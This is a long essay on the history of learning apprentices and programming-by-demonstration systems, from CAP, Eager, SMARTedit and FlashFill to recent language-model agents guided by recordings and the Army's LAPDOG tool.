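The features that mattered seem to have changed little from term to term. Blum could permanently discard predictors that did badly early on and lose almost no accuracy later. A seminar's name still predicted its time and place well even after both had changed. This stable relationship is rather like a determination, except that Blum's program found the important features from the data, whereas somebody had to supply them to LEAP.

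### Acting only when confident

Pattie Maes and Robyn Kozierok at the MIT Media Laboratory built programs that could also act on a habit without asking. *Learning Interface Agents* (1993) describes one that sorted email and another that responded to meeting invitations. Maes and Kozierok expected the approach to work only where users often repeat themselves and differ from one another. If everyone had the same habits, a hand-built knowledge base might do better. They also doubted that anyone could give a program enough knowledge to make sense of everything a user does, since people don't always behave rationally.

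Their programs stored each situation with the user's response and made no general rules. When a new invitation arrived, the meeting program compared 32 features of the meeting and the user's schedule with past cases, giving more weight to features that had correlated with particular responses. It then predicted a response from the five most similar cases.

It also calculated how confident it was. Kozierok and Maes (1992), in *A Learning Interface Agent for Scheduling Meetings*, used a formula that amounts to:

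confidence = (1 − (d₁/n₁) / (d₂/n₂)) × (n₁ + n₂)/5

Here n₁ is how many of the five cases had the predicted response and were similar enough to count, and d₁ is the distance to the nearest case with that response. The values n₂ and d₂ are the corresponding count and distance for cases with a different response. Suppose the user declined four of the five similar invitations, the nearest at a distance of 2, and accepted one at a distance of 4. The confidence in "decline" is 1 − (2/4)/(4/1), or about 0.88. If only two past cases were similar enough, one declined at a distance of 2 and one accepted at 4, the confidence would be (1 − 2/4) × 2/5 = 0.2.

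The user set two thresholds. Above the "tell-me" threshold, the program suggested a response. Above the higher "do-it" threshold, it responded on the user's behalf and could list afterwards what it had done. Users could set different thresholds for different actions, with a higher one for anything hard to undo. If they asked why the program had made a suggestion, it showed them the similar cases. Unlike LEAP's explanations, these cases showed what the user had done before but not why it made sense.

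The program did ask for reasons in one limited way. When it predicted wrongly, the user could say that it had misjudged the importance of the person who called the meeting, of another participant or of the topic. If a user accepted an invitation that the program had predicted she would decline, and gave the caller as her reason, the program raised the caller's importance rating.

The published test simulated a professor, her director and six students, mostly modelled on real people. Kozierok and Maes gave each one a timetable and preferences, invented several months of invitations, and chose responses to match. The seven programs they reported on eventually made mostly correct predictions, with high confidence in most of the correct ones and low confidence in almost all the wrong ones. But because the responses followed from assigned preferences, there was always a pattern to find. Maes and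 Kozierok expected real users to be less consistent and the programs to take longer to learn from them. They were still testing the meeting program in their own office.

Mitchell's calendar provides better evidence that a confidence threshold can work. When Winnow predicted durations only for the half of the meetings where its vote was most decisive, it was right 86 per cent of the time, compared with 71 per cent for all meetings. CAP's accuracy rose from 63 per cent on all meetings to about 70 per cent on half of them. The threshold was less reliable for the day of the week. The strictest settings made Winnow's predictions for Mitchell somewhat less accurate, which Blum could not explain.

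### One explained example or hundreds without explanations

LEAP could learn its rule about NOR gates from a single circuit, but it depended on a theory that somebody had already written. CAP learned from 180 meetings at a time and still got more than a third of Mitchell's meeting locations wrong, though the two programs worked in fields too different for a fair comparison.

Learning without explanations can take many mistakes even when a habit is perfectly regular. Blum analysed an ideal case in which *r* rules, each with two conditions, are never wrong, and at least one of them applies to every meeting. If there are *n* pairs of features to consider, Winnow makes at most

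2*r* × log₁.₅(3*n*)

mistakes. CAP used 12 features to predict locations, which make 66 pairs. With ten perfect rules, the limit is 260 mistakes, however many meetings there are. This is a worst case, not a forecast. On Mitchell's real calendar, Winnow got more than 400 locations wrong, so no ten unchanging rules of this kind can have covered his meetings.

A theory of scheduling would make some of this learning unnecessary. The best single feature for predicting the location of Mitchell's meetings was the number of people, presumably because a room has to hold everyone. One of Blum's other methods looked up past meetings in a table and treated each number as a separate value, so what it had learned about meetings of nine people didn't help with a meeting of ten. A program given each room's seating capacity could handle both sizes. It could also reject a room that was too small, even if the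 user had often booked it for similar meetings.

But a theory of this kind would still leave many suitable rooms and times. Choosing among them takes control knowledge, which a theory may provide little of. Mitchell may have given visitors from one department half an hour because their business was short, or because they usually had to leave for a class. He may also have just got used to it. Then there would be no further reason for a program to find, and an apprentice could at most predict the habit.

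### When the reason has gone

Suppose the ceiling of a professor's office starts to leak in October. Her secretary moves her meetings with individual students to a small room down the corridor, and after a few corrections the calendar program offers that room by default. Builders repair the ceiling in December. The program still offers the small room, and the secretary keeps accepting it because it is available and large enough.

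Forgetting old meetings does not solve this problem. By spring, the latest 180 meetings all date from after the repair, but they still support the rule because each default the professor accepted became a new example. The rule's record is now nearly perfect. Maes and Kozierok's program would also assign very high confidence to its prediction, since the most similar cases would all agree. With a low enough "do-it" threshold, it would book the room without asking. If the professor asked why, it would show her a list of earlier student meetings in the same room, with no information about the ceiling.

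When the seminar moved to Friday, by contrast, a default of Monday was wrong and somebody had to correct it. A program that learns only from corrections can detect when a habit stops working, but not when the habit still works and has become unnecessary. The same effect makes accuracy figures harder to interpret, because an accepted default counts as a correct prediction even if the user had no preference and might have entered something else in an empty box.

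A rule that included its reason, "if the office is unusable, use the small room", would stop applying once the repair was recorded, but someone would still have to enter both the leak and the repair. Kozierok and Maes planned a simpler remedy, letting users tell the program that parts of their recent behaviour would be a poorer guide in future. They thought this would be necessary in places like universities, where timetables change often but people's general preferences don't. *PTIME* (Berry, Gervasio and colleagues, 2011) presented a later calendar assistant that learned preferences unobtrusively but also let users state what they required of a new meeting. Either feature would let the secretary move the students back to the office if she remembered why they had left it.

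## How can a program know which procedure a demonstration was meant to show?

CAP predicted single choices, such as the room for a meeting. Other programs were designed to automate whole procedures, such as numbering a list or reformatting a bibliography. In programming by demonstration, a user creates a program by performing the task on examples and letting the computer generalize.

A macro recorder also captures a user's actions, but it can only replay them. In *EAGER*, Cypher (1991) describes a user who selects "William" in a letter that begins "Dear William", then "Mrs. Julie Kincaid" in one that begins "Dear Mrs. Julie Kincaid". A person can see that she wants everything after "Dear". A macro recorder can't generalize this way, so it fails on "Dear Ms. Atkins".

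LEAP also generalized from a single demonstration, but it could check the engineer's circuit against a specification. The user of a demonstration program is often not an expert, and usually only her actions indicate what she wants. The program must choose among candidate procedures that would all have produced the recorded actions, without a theory that could prove one of them correct.

### Five rules for one cursor movement

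Suppose a user has a long list of names and wants to insert a tab before each surname. In "Dr. Alice J. Smith", she places the cursor before "Smith". The table lists five rules that would put it there and shows the text that would follow the cursor if a program applied each rule to later names. A dash means the rule finds no place for the cursor.

| Rule | Dr. Alice J. Smith | Prof. Omar Khan | Maya McKay | Anna van Dyk |
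|---|---|---|---|---|
| Character position 13, counting from 0 | Smith | an | – | – |
| After the third space | Smith | – | – | – |
| After "J. " | Smith | – | – | – |
| Before the last word | Smith | Khan | McKay | Dyk |
| Before the last capital letter | Smith | Khan | Kay | Dyk |
| *What the user does* | Smith | Khan | McKay | van Dyk |

The second name eliminates the first three rules. "Maya McKay" eliminates the rule about capitals, which leaves only "before the last word". Then the program reaches "Anna van Dyk" and puts the cursor before "Dyk", and the user moves it back to before "van". She meant "before the surname", which none of the five rules expresses. Until then the program only needed more examples, but now it needs a concept it doesn't have, just as DISCIPLE lacked the concept of temperature in the loudspeaker example.

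The choice of examples matters as well as the number. If the user had done "Maya McKay" straight after "Dr. Alice J. Smith", two examples would have eliminated as many rules as three did. In *Showing versus Doing*, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016) found in two experiments that people changed their behaviour when they meant to show a task instead of just doing it. Standard algorithms for inferring goals from behaviour learned better from the demonstrations meant for teaching. But a user can choose the most helpful name only if she knows which rules the program is considering, and someone who has never thought of looking for the last capital letter has no reason to pick McKay.

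### Letting the user check the next step

Cypher's program, Eager, predicted the user's next action and showed it to her. It ran in the background of HyperCard, an Apple program for building stacks of linked cards, and constantly looked for repetition, so the user didn't have to announce a demonstration.

In one of Cypher's examples, a user copies the subject lines from a stack of messages. On one card she copies words 2 to 3 of the first line, "Trial info", and on the next card words 2 to 5, "Some more good ideas". Eager infers that she is copying from the second word to the last, because HyperCard also reports that the line has three words on the first of these cards and five on the second. Without those word counts, Eager might predict that she would stop at word 7 on the third card.

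Eager displayed an icon once it had matched the steps of a second round with those of the first. From then on, it highlighted in green the menu item, button or text it predicted the user would select next. She confirmed the prediction by selecting that item, and if she did something else, Eager revised its program. Once she was satisfied, she could click the icon to let Eager finish. She never had to read a general rule or answer a question, and checking the predictions took no extra work because she was doing the task anyway.

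Cypher gave seven people three repetitive tasks each without telling them about Eager. They did 17 of the 21 tasks correctly, and Eager detected the pattern in all 17, even though people used different commands and some corrected small mistakes. Six of the seven clicked on the icon. Three of these clicked as soon as it appeared, without first following the highlighting meant to let them check the program.

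All seven participants felt uncomfortable when Eager took over. In response, Cypher made Eager save a copy of anything it was about to change and added a mode in which it paused for approval before each action. The trial's tasks had definite patterns, so it showed that Eager could detect these patterns but didn't measure how often it would misinterpret people's own work. Cypher planned a field study to measure that.

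Highlighting also can't show when a program will stop. A user who deletes two documents from a folder and sees Eager highlight the third can't tell whether it will stop at the end of the folder or go on to delete everything else on the disk. As a precaution, Eager stopped at the end of the smallest structure that contained the items. It could not handle tasks that depended on facts outside HyperCard, such as deleting the names of people who were no longer friends.

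### Keeping every rule that fits

*Programming by demonstration using version space algebra* (Lau, Wolfman and colleagues, 2001) describes SMARTedit, a text editor that took a more systematic approach by keeping every rule that fit the examples. Such a set of rules is called a version space. DISCIPLE's plausible version space kept only two bounds of such a set.

Tom Mitchell's original version spaces contained rules whose output is yes or no. Lau and colleagues extended them to rules that produce other results, such as a new cursor position, and devised an algebra for building large version spaces from small ones. A union pools different ways to do the same thing, such as finding a place by its row and column or by searching for nearby text. A join combines parts that belong together, such as the successive steps of a program. Joins save space. If a program has five steps and 20 rules fit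 each step, then 20⁵ = 3.2 million programs fit the demonstration, but the editor has to store only 100 rules.

SMARTedit could make predictions before it had settled on one rule, because the remaining rules voted. Each rule *f* had a probability, and the probability of a result *o* for an input *i* was the total for the rules that produced it:

P(*o*) = Σ P(*f*), over all rules *f* with *f*(*i*) = *o*.

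Suppose the five cursor rules have equal weight. When the program reaches "Prof. Omar Khan", two rules vote for the place before "Khan" and one votes for the place before "an". The other two don't match any place in the name. The program therefore gets the name right without having chosen between the last-word rule and the last-capital-letter rule.

Rules seldom have equal weight, and the weighting can favour a wrong guess. In Lau and colleagues' example, a user deletes the comments from a web page. Every comment starts with the same four-character marker, and the word "sample" comes just before the first comment. The rules that fit her first cursor movement include moving forward 42 characters, moving to row 4 and column 21, moving to just after "ample", and moving to just before the marker. SMARTedit's first guess for the second comment was the end of "example", with a probability of 36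 per cent. The correct position ranked second, at 26 per cent.

SMARTedit made the mistake because its designers had treated five-character search strings as the most likely, so it ranked "ample" above the four-character marker. Once the user had chosen the right place, the rules about "ample", rows and columns no longer fitted, and SMARTedit found the third comment with a probability of 93 per cent.

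Lau and colleagues tested SMARTedit on 30 repetitive editing tasks, which one of the researchers demonstrated. In nine tasks, SMARTedit needed one example to get all the remaining cases right, and in another nine it needed two. The task that needed the most examples had 117 repetitions and took 19. Two rules gave the same results until the nineteenth case, where an array of numbers ran over the end of a row. Three examples would have been enough if SMARTedit had received that case earlier.

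Six computer science students then did seven tasks, first with SMARTedit's help and then by hand. On average, SMARTedit saved these beginners time only when a task had more than about 15 repetitions. Two of its designers began to save time after five repetitions on the one task they timed. The last task contained a loop within a loop, and only one student completed it as intended. As with Eager, the demonstration didn't include the reason for stopping. SMARTedit couldn't learn when to leave the inner loop, so the user had to tell it each time, but the students assumed that it would work this out from what they did.

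### Picking one program out of ten million

Someone tidying a column of data wants to type one example and have the computer fill in the rest. Microsoft would not release FlashFill, an Excel feature that does this, until it could learn common tasks from a single example.

*Automating String Processing in Spreadsheets Using Input-Output Examples* (Gulwani, 2011) described the method behind it. Gulwani had studied Excel help forums, where people most often explained what they wanted by giving examples. One user wanted to extract phone numbers from lines of product data. An expert suggested taking the 12 characters after the first closing bracket, but one line had no bracket. The expert then suggested finding the first hyphen and taking it along with the three characters before it and the eight after it, but another line had a hyphen in a name. The third suggestion, to look for the pattern ???-???-????,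 worked.

Gulwani pointed out that the expert could have required every question mark to be a digit, or the number to start with 865, and this might not have changed the result on this user's data. For a single spreadsheet, a program therefore needs only a rule that gives the same results on the user's rows as the one she has in mind. If the list had contained no name like McKay, "before the last capital letter" would have worked as well as "before the last word". LEAP's rules needed to be more reliable because VEXED would apply them to circuits that nobody had yet thought of.

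Gulwani designed a language for such programs that was expressive enough for common tasks but small enough to search quickly. One of his examples extracts surnames by taking the word before a comma or, if there is no comma, the last word. This handles "Bill Gates, Sr." but would return "Dyk" for "Anna van Dyk". The language could express an exception for a lower-case word between two spaces, which would cover "van". It could not in general separate names like "Helena Bonham Carter", whose surname is Bonham Carter, from names like "Jessica Mary Parker", whose surname is only Parker. Both have three capitalized words, and how many of them belong to the surname depends on the person.

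Even within this language, a single example can fit a huge number of programs. *Predicting a Correct Program in Programming by Example* (Singh and Gulwani, 2015) describes a user changing "Roger" to "Mr. Roger", which more than ten million programs can do. Some of them treat the "r" in "Mr." as a fixed letter, while others copy it from the end of "Roger" and would turn "Simon" into "Mn. Simon".

Treating short pieces of text as fixed would avoid this, but it would fail for another user who changes "Mark Sipser" to "M.Sipser". The "M" has to come from the name, or "Louis Johnson" would become "M.Johnson". Singh and Gulwani therefore used machine learning to weigh many clues, including the length of the piece, whether its neighbours are fixed, and how often people need a particular pattern. They trained the ranking on tasks with known answers. The ranking only had to put at least one correct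 program above all the incorrect ones, since any correct program gives the right output.

On more than 175 tasks from the Excel team and help forums, FlashFill needed an average of 4.17 examples per task with an earlier handmade ranking that favoured simple programs. The learned ranking reduced this to 1.48, and a single example was enough for 74 per cent of the tasks.

This suggests that people's spreadsheet tasks have a lot in common. But the ranking favours the procedure that users generally want, which may not be what this user wants. In the remaining 26 per cent of tasks, someone had to notice that the first program was wrong. Gulwani's method could help by asking the user for the right output on rows with several possible interpretations.

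### Why users gave up on these programs

In *Why PBD Systems Fail*, written five years before FlashFill appeared in Excel, Lau (2008) reviewed her experience with SMARTedit and two later programs. Sheepdog learned to fix Windows settings from recordings of experts, and CoScripter turned recorded web tasks into scripts that people could share. Lau observed that no programming-by-demonstration technology was yet widely used and considered poor usability a critical barrier.

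SMARTedit had no good way to deal with a mistake in a demonstration. If the user made one, or wanted something that SMARTedit couldn't express, no rule fitted all the examples. The version space became empty, the program stopped making predictions, and the user had to start again. A user who placed the cursor before "van" would get the same result as one who had clicked in the wrong place by accident. She would get no sign that her example was fine and that the program couldn't represent a surname.

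CoScripter's failures were harder to see. If it misinterpreted one step, the rest of the script usually went wrong, yet it could still report that it had finished successfully. Few users watched closely enough to notice. Eager's method of checking has the same problem, because a person who has seen three correct predictions may not be watching when the program reaches the first "van" several hundred rows later.

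Users wanted to correct a wrong rule directly instead of giving more examples. SMARTedit displayed its rules, but in terms such as "set the CharWeight to 1", which meant "make the text bold". With Sheepdog, the only way to find out what a procedure would do was to run it. The system administrators it was built for worried that one of their procedures might wipe a client's hard disk. Lau noted that 99 per cent accuracy does little to reassure users if the other 1 per cent can destroy data. CoScripter wrote its scripts as plain-text steps that users could read and edit, so that they could catch a misunderstanding before it did harm.

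Many users also thought that teaching a program took longer than doing a short job by hand. FlashFill took less time to teach because it was part of a program people already had open and usually needed only one example. It also let them judge the results in a column without reading a rule. That is sensible for a list of names, where a mistake is easy to undo, but it would have been no use to Sheepdog's administrators.

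### Recordings for language-model agents

Language models have the concept of a surname, which the earlier programs lacked. A model can apply the instruction "put the cursor before the surname" to "Anna van Dyk" without anyone defining a surname in terms of spaces and capitals, and it may well guess the instruction from the first example.

But a larger vocabulary also gives the model more candidates. In the Netherlands, people file Anna van Dyk under D, so a user there who is preparing an alphabetical index might want the cursor before "Dyk" rather than "van". "The surname" and "the word to file under" give the same result for Smith, Khan and McKay, so those three demonstrations don't show which one the user meant, even if the model's vocabulary includes both.

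Recent systems use a recording to guide an agent, a model that operates a computer by itself. *UI-Mate* (2026) describes one for the Mac that works as follows:

1. **Record.** The user performs the task once. The system saves the video, mouse movements and keystrokes, groups them into actions, and extracts a picture of the screen at each action and another just after it.
2. **Interpret.** A model that can read images describes each action from its two pictures, then groups the steps into named subtasks. The user can revise the result, and the system stores her changes separately so that the model can't overwrite them.
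3. **Guide.** When the user attaches the recording to a new task, the agent receives the recorded steps for the current subtask and a record of its progress, but decides for itself what to do on the screen in front of it.

This should make the agent less fragile than a macro, since it can adapt when a button has moved. *LearnAct* (2025) divides similar work on phones among three agents. One extracts knowledge from demonstrations, another finds the knowledge relevant to a new task, and the third performs the task.

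Grouping the steps seems to help. *How Should Agents Read Demonstrations?* (2026) compared ways of presenting the same recording and found that a hierarchy of steps worked better than a flat list of actions. A simple program can convert the list into a hierarchy without asking the user for more input. The hierarchy makes a procedure easier to follow, but its headings are still an interpretation. If the recording shows a user moving to each surname, "go to surname" and "go to filing word" are both reasonable headings.

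*VideoAgentTrek* (2025) trains agents on unlabelled videos of people using computers. A model writes a "thought" for each step in the first person, as though it were the user's own reason. Its instructions are to rely mainly on pictures from the start and end of the step, to treat speech as a "weak hint for why", and to avoid hedging. This may be a practical way to produce training data, but it can easily present an interpretation as fact, because the model has to write a confident reason even when the reason for a click is unclear.

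A fair test of whether a model has understood a demonstration has to separate the procedure from its goal. *LegacyWorld* (2026) compares two kinds of instructions for agents that operate older software. People write the first kind, with advice from experts where needed. Gemini 3.1 Pro writes the second from a single recording of the task done correctly, and nobody edits the result. Both kinds come with the same task details and an example of the expected response, and the same definition of success applies to both. The model therefore has to reconstruct how the expert did the task, but not what she was trying to achieve. *LegacyWorld* states this limit and treats recordings as an aid to capturing a workflow, not as a standard of correctness.

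Users may still convey more of what they want by demonstrating than by writing. In *ALLOY*, Li and colleagues (2025) turned demonstrations into editable workflows for language-model agents. According to *How Should Agents Read Demonstrations?*, this approach captured users' intent better than written prompts did. Several participants found demonstrating easier because they already knew how to do the task and didn't have to plan how to describe it. One preferred to get a rough workflow from the demonstration and then adjust it, much as Lau's users had wanted to edit the rules.

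### Talking while demonstrating

The user with the list of names could prevent most of the confusion by saying "I'm going to the surname" as she moved the cursor. LEAP and SMARTedit could not have used the remark, but a language model can, and products now let users explain what they are doing. Anthropic added workflow recording to its browser extension in December 2025, according to its *Claude in Chrome Release Notes* (2025). In July 2026, Android Authority's *Forget prompts* (2026) reported a new feature that lets users teach Anthropic's Claude a task by recording the screen and narrating what they do.

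Some people combine showing and telling without being told to. In *Direct Manipulation and Natural Language Programming, Together at Last?* (2026), participants made a change by hand in a graphical interface and then asked the computer in words to generalize it. Adding words makes sense because one demonstration can show exactly what the change is, but not where else it should apply.

Words can also refer back to a movement that is hard to describe. *Just Like This* (2026) considers how people show a computer the way something should move. A user could trace a path on the screen and later ask for "the same path, but slower". The paper argues that an agent can't work out how a particular user wants objects to behave from general knowledge of how they behave, and proposes that future agents keep a user's words linked to the movements they accompanied.

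There is less evidence on how much narration improves an agent's work. *Video-as-Experience* (2026) tested a model with about nine billion parameters that watches and listens to tutorial videos, performs the task, and can then watch a recording of its own attempt. On OSWorld, a standard set of computer tasks, its success rate was 22 per cent higher in relative terms than that of the language model it was built on. If the original model completed 30 tasks in 100, the new one would complete about 37. The gain is useful, but it comes from the whole method, so it doesn't show how much the spoken words contributed. An agent that watches its own attempt can detect that a step failed, but if it has inferred the wrong goal, it will check its work against that goal.

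*Learning from Online Videos at Inference Time for Computer-Use Agents* (2025) comes closer to separating the two. Its experiments on OSWorld and WebArena, a set of tasks in a web browser, include a condition in which the agent gets only the transcript of a tutorial, without the pictures. This measures how well the agent does with words alone. Finding out whether a user should talk while recording would also require comparing the same demonstration with and without its sound. Tutorials are a favourable case because their makers set out to explain a task to strangers. A person recording her own routine may say "now I do this one" without explaining why she chose it.

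An agent could ask the person giving the demonstration. *Just Like This* proposes that agents request whatever kind of evidence they need, whether that is a word or another movement. There is little evidence on how well such questions work for language-model agents, but the older results indicate what a good question would be. SMARTedit needed 19 examples for the array task because the decisive case came late, and a question about that case would have made 16 of them unnecessary. For the list of names, an agent could skip the hundreds of people named Smith or Khan and ask where the cursor should go in "Anna van Dyk", because its candidate rules put the cursor in different places there.

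The condition for applying a rule is often the hardest thing to ask about. *ValiAssist* (2026) presents a tool for programming teachers who check feedback written by a language model. The teacher revises the feedback on one student's work, and the tool infers a rule for revising the feedback on other students' work. Suppose she deletes a comment about badly named variables. She may think that the comment is wrong, that names don't matter yet in the first week, or that this student has more urgent problems. The revision shows what to change but not in which other cases. No formal test can settle that condition, because a language model has to judge whether each student's work meets it. *ValiAssist* therefore has the teacher inspect the cases the rule would cover. She can then correct a rule that would delete the comment for every student, if she remembers that she had only one student in mind.

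## Why did so few learning apprentices leave the laboratory?

Most learning apprentices had few users other than their builders. The table lists the use reported in published accounts. The last two entries are programming-by-demonstration tools, which reached far more people.

| System | Who used it | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| LEAP | Its developers; students used VEXED without it | Experiments only |
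| ODYSSEUS | Its developers, with a doctor's work on two cases | Experiments only |
| PROTOS | A teacher, with a clinic's cases | Experiments only |
| CAP | Tom Mitchell, his secretary and a second user | About two years of meetings in Mitchell's case |
| DISCIPLE-RKF | Officers on two courses at the US Army War College | From 2001 |
| Task learning in Command Post of the Future | US Army units | From summer 2010 |
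| FlashFill | Excel users | From 2013 |

Researchers seldom explain in print why nobody adopted their program, so the reasons have to be pieced together. The builders did report some obstacles, such as slow proofs and unwilling users. Other explanations fit the timing but have much less evidence.

### Paying for the theory in advance

Explanation-based learning needs a great deal of knowledge about a field at the outset, as Ellman notes. In *Machine Learning*, a review of the subject, Dietterich judged what such a program then adds by a strict standard, preferring to say that a program already knows everything it has been told or could infer, however long the inference would take. By this standard, a program learns nothing by finding a faster route to a conclusion it could already have inferred. But suppose it knows that three jacks beat two queens at poker, and that three tens beat two eights.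 It learns something if it concludes that three of a kind always beats a pair, because its facts don't imply this.

By this definition, LEAP's rule about NOR gates was a shortcut through its circuit theory. Dietterich also discussed a definition that counts shortcuts as learning. Shortcuts can be useful, but the owner of a learning apprentice had to supply most of the knowledge before the program could learn anything, and the reason for having an apprentice was to avoid that work.

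This could take a lot of work. To justify one rule of the Dipmeter Advisor, researchers had to assemble some 65 beliefs by hand. *Graphical Knowledge Acquisition for Visually-Oriented Planning Domains* (Joseph, 1992) describes APPRENTICE, a program meant to make this kind of work easier. It let people draw a theory for PRODIGY, a general-purpose planning program at Carnegie Mellon University. To describe how to drill a hole, for example, an expert first draws the objects, such as a drill, a drill bit, a vise and a part. She then draws the relations between them, such as the vise holding the part, and finally the actions, such as putting the part in the vise. APPRENTICE converts the drawings into PRODIGY's code.

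Thirty-two AI students used APPRENTICE to build theories of their own choice, including one for a sliding-tile puzzle and one for DNA molecules. In a second study, people built theories both by drawing and in a text editor. Drawing was faster for everyone except a PRODIGY expert, and people made fewer errors answering questions about the drawn theories. This is good evidence that better tools can make it easier to build a small theory about visible objects. Joseph left control rules and non-visual fields to future work, and a theory of how glue cures against steel, for example, would be much harder to draw.

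Other researchers stopped trying to learn from experts' actions and built better forms for experts to fill in. In *Knowledge-acquisition tools with explicit problem-solving models*, Birmingham and Klinker (1993) reviewed six tools that each started with a ready-made method for one type of task. One of them, Salt, could build a program to configure lifts. Salt prompted the expert for how to choose a starting value for each part of the design, what limits applied, and what to change if the design broke a limit. It checked the answers for gaps and contradictions, then generated the program.

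Birmingham and Klinker list about 20 expert systems built with the six tools, for jobs from diagnosing faults in a steel-rolling mill to helping doctors follow cancer-treatment plans. These tools offered some of what a learning apprentice promised, without needing a theory that could prove an expert's action was right. But a programmer had to write the method for each type of task, and none of the tools helped to analyse a new type. The expert also had to state the knowledge, and Birmingham and Klinker acknowledge that experts often find it difficult or impossible to explain their reasoning.

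Even after someone had written a theory for it, an apprentice could learn little outside that theory. Zito-Wolf (1991), in *Learning Search Control Knowledge*, a review of Steven Minton's book on PRODIGY, argued that treating every explanation as a proof excludes much of what people learn from experience, such as rough knowledge of what an action will lead to. He thought it untenable to require a complete and correct theory in fields where events are uncertain and almost anything might be relevant. LEAP had this problem with capacitance. A bigger theory would have covered more circuits, but it would have been harder to write and probably slower to search.

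### Correct rules that slow a program down

PRODIGY also showed that learning correct rules can make a program slower. Minton, Carbonell and colleagues called PRODIGY a learning apprentice in *Improving the effectiveness of explanation based learning* (1986), although in Minton's main experiments it learned from its own attempts to solve problems and not from an expert at work.

As PRODIGY builds a plan, it repeatedly chooses which goal to pursue, which action to use and which objects to apply it to. A learned control rule can save time by excluding a choice that is bound to fail. But PRODIGY has to check whether the rule applies, and this takes time even when it doesn't. According to Minton, Carbonell and colleagues (1987), in *Acquiring effective search control rules*, the total benefit of using such knowledge has to outweigh the total cost of these checks. Suppose PRODIGY checks a rule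 *n* times at a cost of *c* each time, and the rule applies *k* times and saves *s* each time. The rule is worth keeping only if

*k* × *s* > *n* × *c*.

Checking whether a learned rule applies can take longer than the time the rule saves, which is known as the utility problem. For example, 1,000 checks at 2 milliseconds each take 2 seconds. If the rule applies ten times and saves 150 milliseconds each time, it saves only 1.5 seconds. The program is then half a second slower with the rule, even if the rule is always right.

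Minton's version of PRODIGY simplified each new rule, then tested it on further problems and discarded it if it took more time than it saved. According to Zito-Wolf, PRODIGY typically kept only about 20 per cent of the rules it generated. With these rules, it solved problems two to three times faster in all three test fields (stacking blocks, moving a robot between rooms, and scheduling jobs in a workshop), close to the speed-up from hand-written control rules.

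Most of the useful rules came from choices that had failed or from goals that had interfered with each other. This is awkward for a learning apprentice, which is mainly shown a competent person's successful choices. Zito-Wolf warned that PRODIGY had been more selective about which successes it learned from, so the comparison may have undervalued learning from success. He also noted that useless rules could be credited with some of the time that good rules saved, making the good ones look worse.

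A later program, *COMPOSER*, replaced PRODIGY's informal way of judging rules with a statistical method that required a random sample of training problems. The utility problem was real, but researchers had ways to control it.

The utility problem also explains little about why so few apprentices left the laboratory. VEXED had only about 50 rules when students found it slow, and the delay came from propagating constraints through the circuit. DISCIPLE-COA ended its evaluation with 342 rules and the best scores. The utility problem would have mattered more if a thousand circuit designers had pooled their rules, as LEAP's developers had suggested, but LEAP never reached that scale.

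### Did expert systems go out of fashion first?

Industry eventually lost interest in expert systems, which may also explain why few people returned to learning apprentices. LEAP and ODYSSEUS both added rules to expert systems, so they had little purpose without them. But the loss of interest can't easily explain why both were still prototypes in the early 1990s, when there was still a need for what they offered. In 1993, Birmingham and Klinker wrote that expert systems had been applied to a wide variety of tasks over the previous decade, and they called the demand on experts and knowledge engineers a central problem. By then LEAP was eight years old, and Wilkins had reported his test of ODYSSEUS three years earlier.

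Competition from statistical learning is a better candidate, because it started early. By its own account, Westinghouse was already profiting from a commercial relative of ID3 by 1986. Mitchell himself moved from using proofs in LEAP to using decision trees in CAP. Statistical methods also had a clear standard of success in Leslie Valiant's "probably approximately correct" learning. Mahadevan and Tadepalli used it to calculate how many examples a learner needs. Dietterich called this standard a major breakthrough because researchers could use it to compare inductive programs.

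These advantages may have drawn people away from learning apprentices, but that is still conjecture. Statistical methods need examples, and a factory assembling a new kind of loudspeaker may have very few. An apprentice that could learn from one explained action would still have been useful there if its theory had been practical to build.

### A learning tool in the Army's command posts

The US Army provides the best-documented exception. Commanders and their staff use a system called Command Post of the Future to plan operations and follow events on shared maps and tables. The Army had deployed thousands of copies since 2004. The system was flexible but required a lot of clicking. When an aircraft came down, for example, someone had to build a storyboard showing a map, the main facts and recommended actions. Just laying out the empty storyboard could take many minutes.

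*Learning By Demonstration to Support Military Planning and Decision Making* (Garvey, Gervasio and colleagues, 2009) described a prototype that let users automate such work by demonstrating it. *Learning by Demonstration Technology for Military Planning and Decision Making* (Myers, Kolojejchick and colleagues, 2011) reported how the Army put the technology into service. A team from SRI International and General Dynamics adapted the technology, which came from a DARPA programme on personal assistants.

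The learning component, LAPDOG, had no theory of warfare. It had an action model, which described what users could do in the software and what information each action needed and produced. A fuller account by the same team, Myers, Kolojejchick and colleagues (2012), in *Learning by Demonstration for a Collaborative Planning Environment*, explains how LAPDOG turned a recording into a procedure:

1. **Connect the steps.** If one action produces a map and the next one centres it, LAPDOG replaces that particular map with a variable. The procedure will then centre whichever map the first step produces.
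2. **Find the loops.** If the user performs the actions A, B, C, D, B, C, D, B, C, D, E, LAPDOG can infer that B, C and D should be repeated for every item in a collection.
3. **Fill in missing links.** A user may copy details from an incident report into a message by reading and retyping them. The recording doesn't show where the words came from, so LAPDOG looks for matching fields in the report and builds a message template from them.

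Even this modest theory took some effort. The team first considered recording basic changes to the data, such as moving an object to the front of its container. That was easy, but it produced long procedures that generalized poorly and were hard to read. The team therefore wrote a software layer that translated these changes into actions a person would recognize, such as centring a map on an object.

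LAPDOG could learn from several demonstrations, but users were generally unwilling to give more than one. This reluctance is one of the better-documented obstacles to learning from experts. A single demonstration could fit several procedures, so LAPDOG usually had to choose among them by rules of thumb. For instance, these favored taking a value from an earlier step over asking the user for it, and a loop over a long list of steps.

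### What the soldiers got

The Army tested the tool in May 2010, during one unit's three-week exercise at Fort Irwin, California. The soldiers could use it as much or as little as they liked. The Army concluded from questionnaires that the tool significantly improved operations and in some situations reduced hours of work to minutes. Myers and colleagues do not report a timed comparison with soldiers who lacked the tool, so the average time saved is unknown.

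Early in the project, the Army asked for the tool sooner than planned, so the team had about nine months instead of roughly two years to produce a finished version. The most important feature the team left out was learning by demonstration for ordinary users. A typical soldier could run procedures from a library but could not create or change them. Only a small group of trained library builders, mostly field-support staff and trainers, could teach the system.

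The team found this restriction difficult to accept but had two reasons for it. A badly taught procedure might damage important data or interfere with the system. Also, few soldiers understood the software well enough to predict what a procedure would do, because they changed posts often and learned much of the software informally from colleagues. Loops were especially difficult because many users found the idea of repetition hard and because selecting a collection of objects required odd gestures in the interface.

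From late summer 2010, a team spent about six months upgrading installations in Iraq and then Afghanistan, staying two to five weeks at each. They asked each unit how it worked and adapted the library to fit. Moving a complicated procedure to another unit required knowing both what its author had intended and how the new unit stored its data. For example, a procedure that read one unit's table of significant events had to be changed to read the next unit's table. LAPDOG could not do this, so experts did it by hand.

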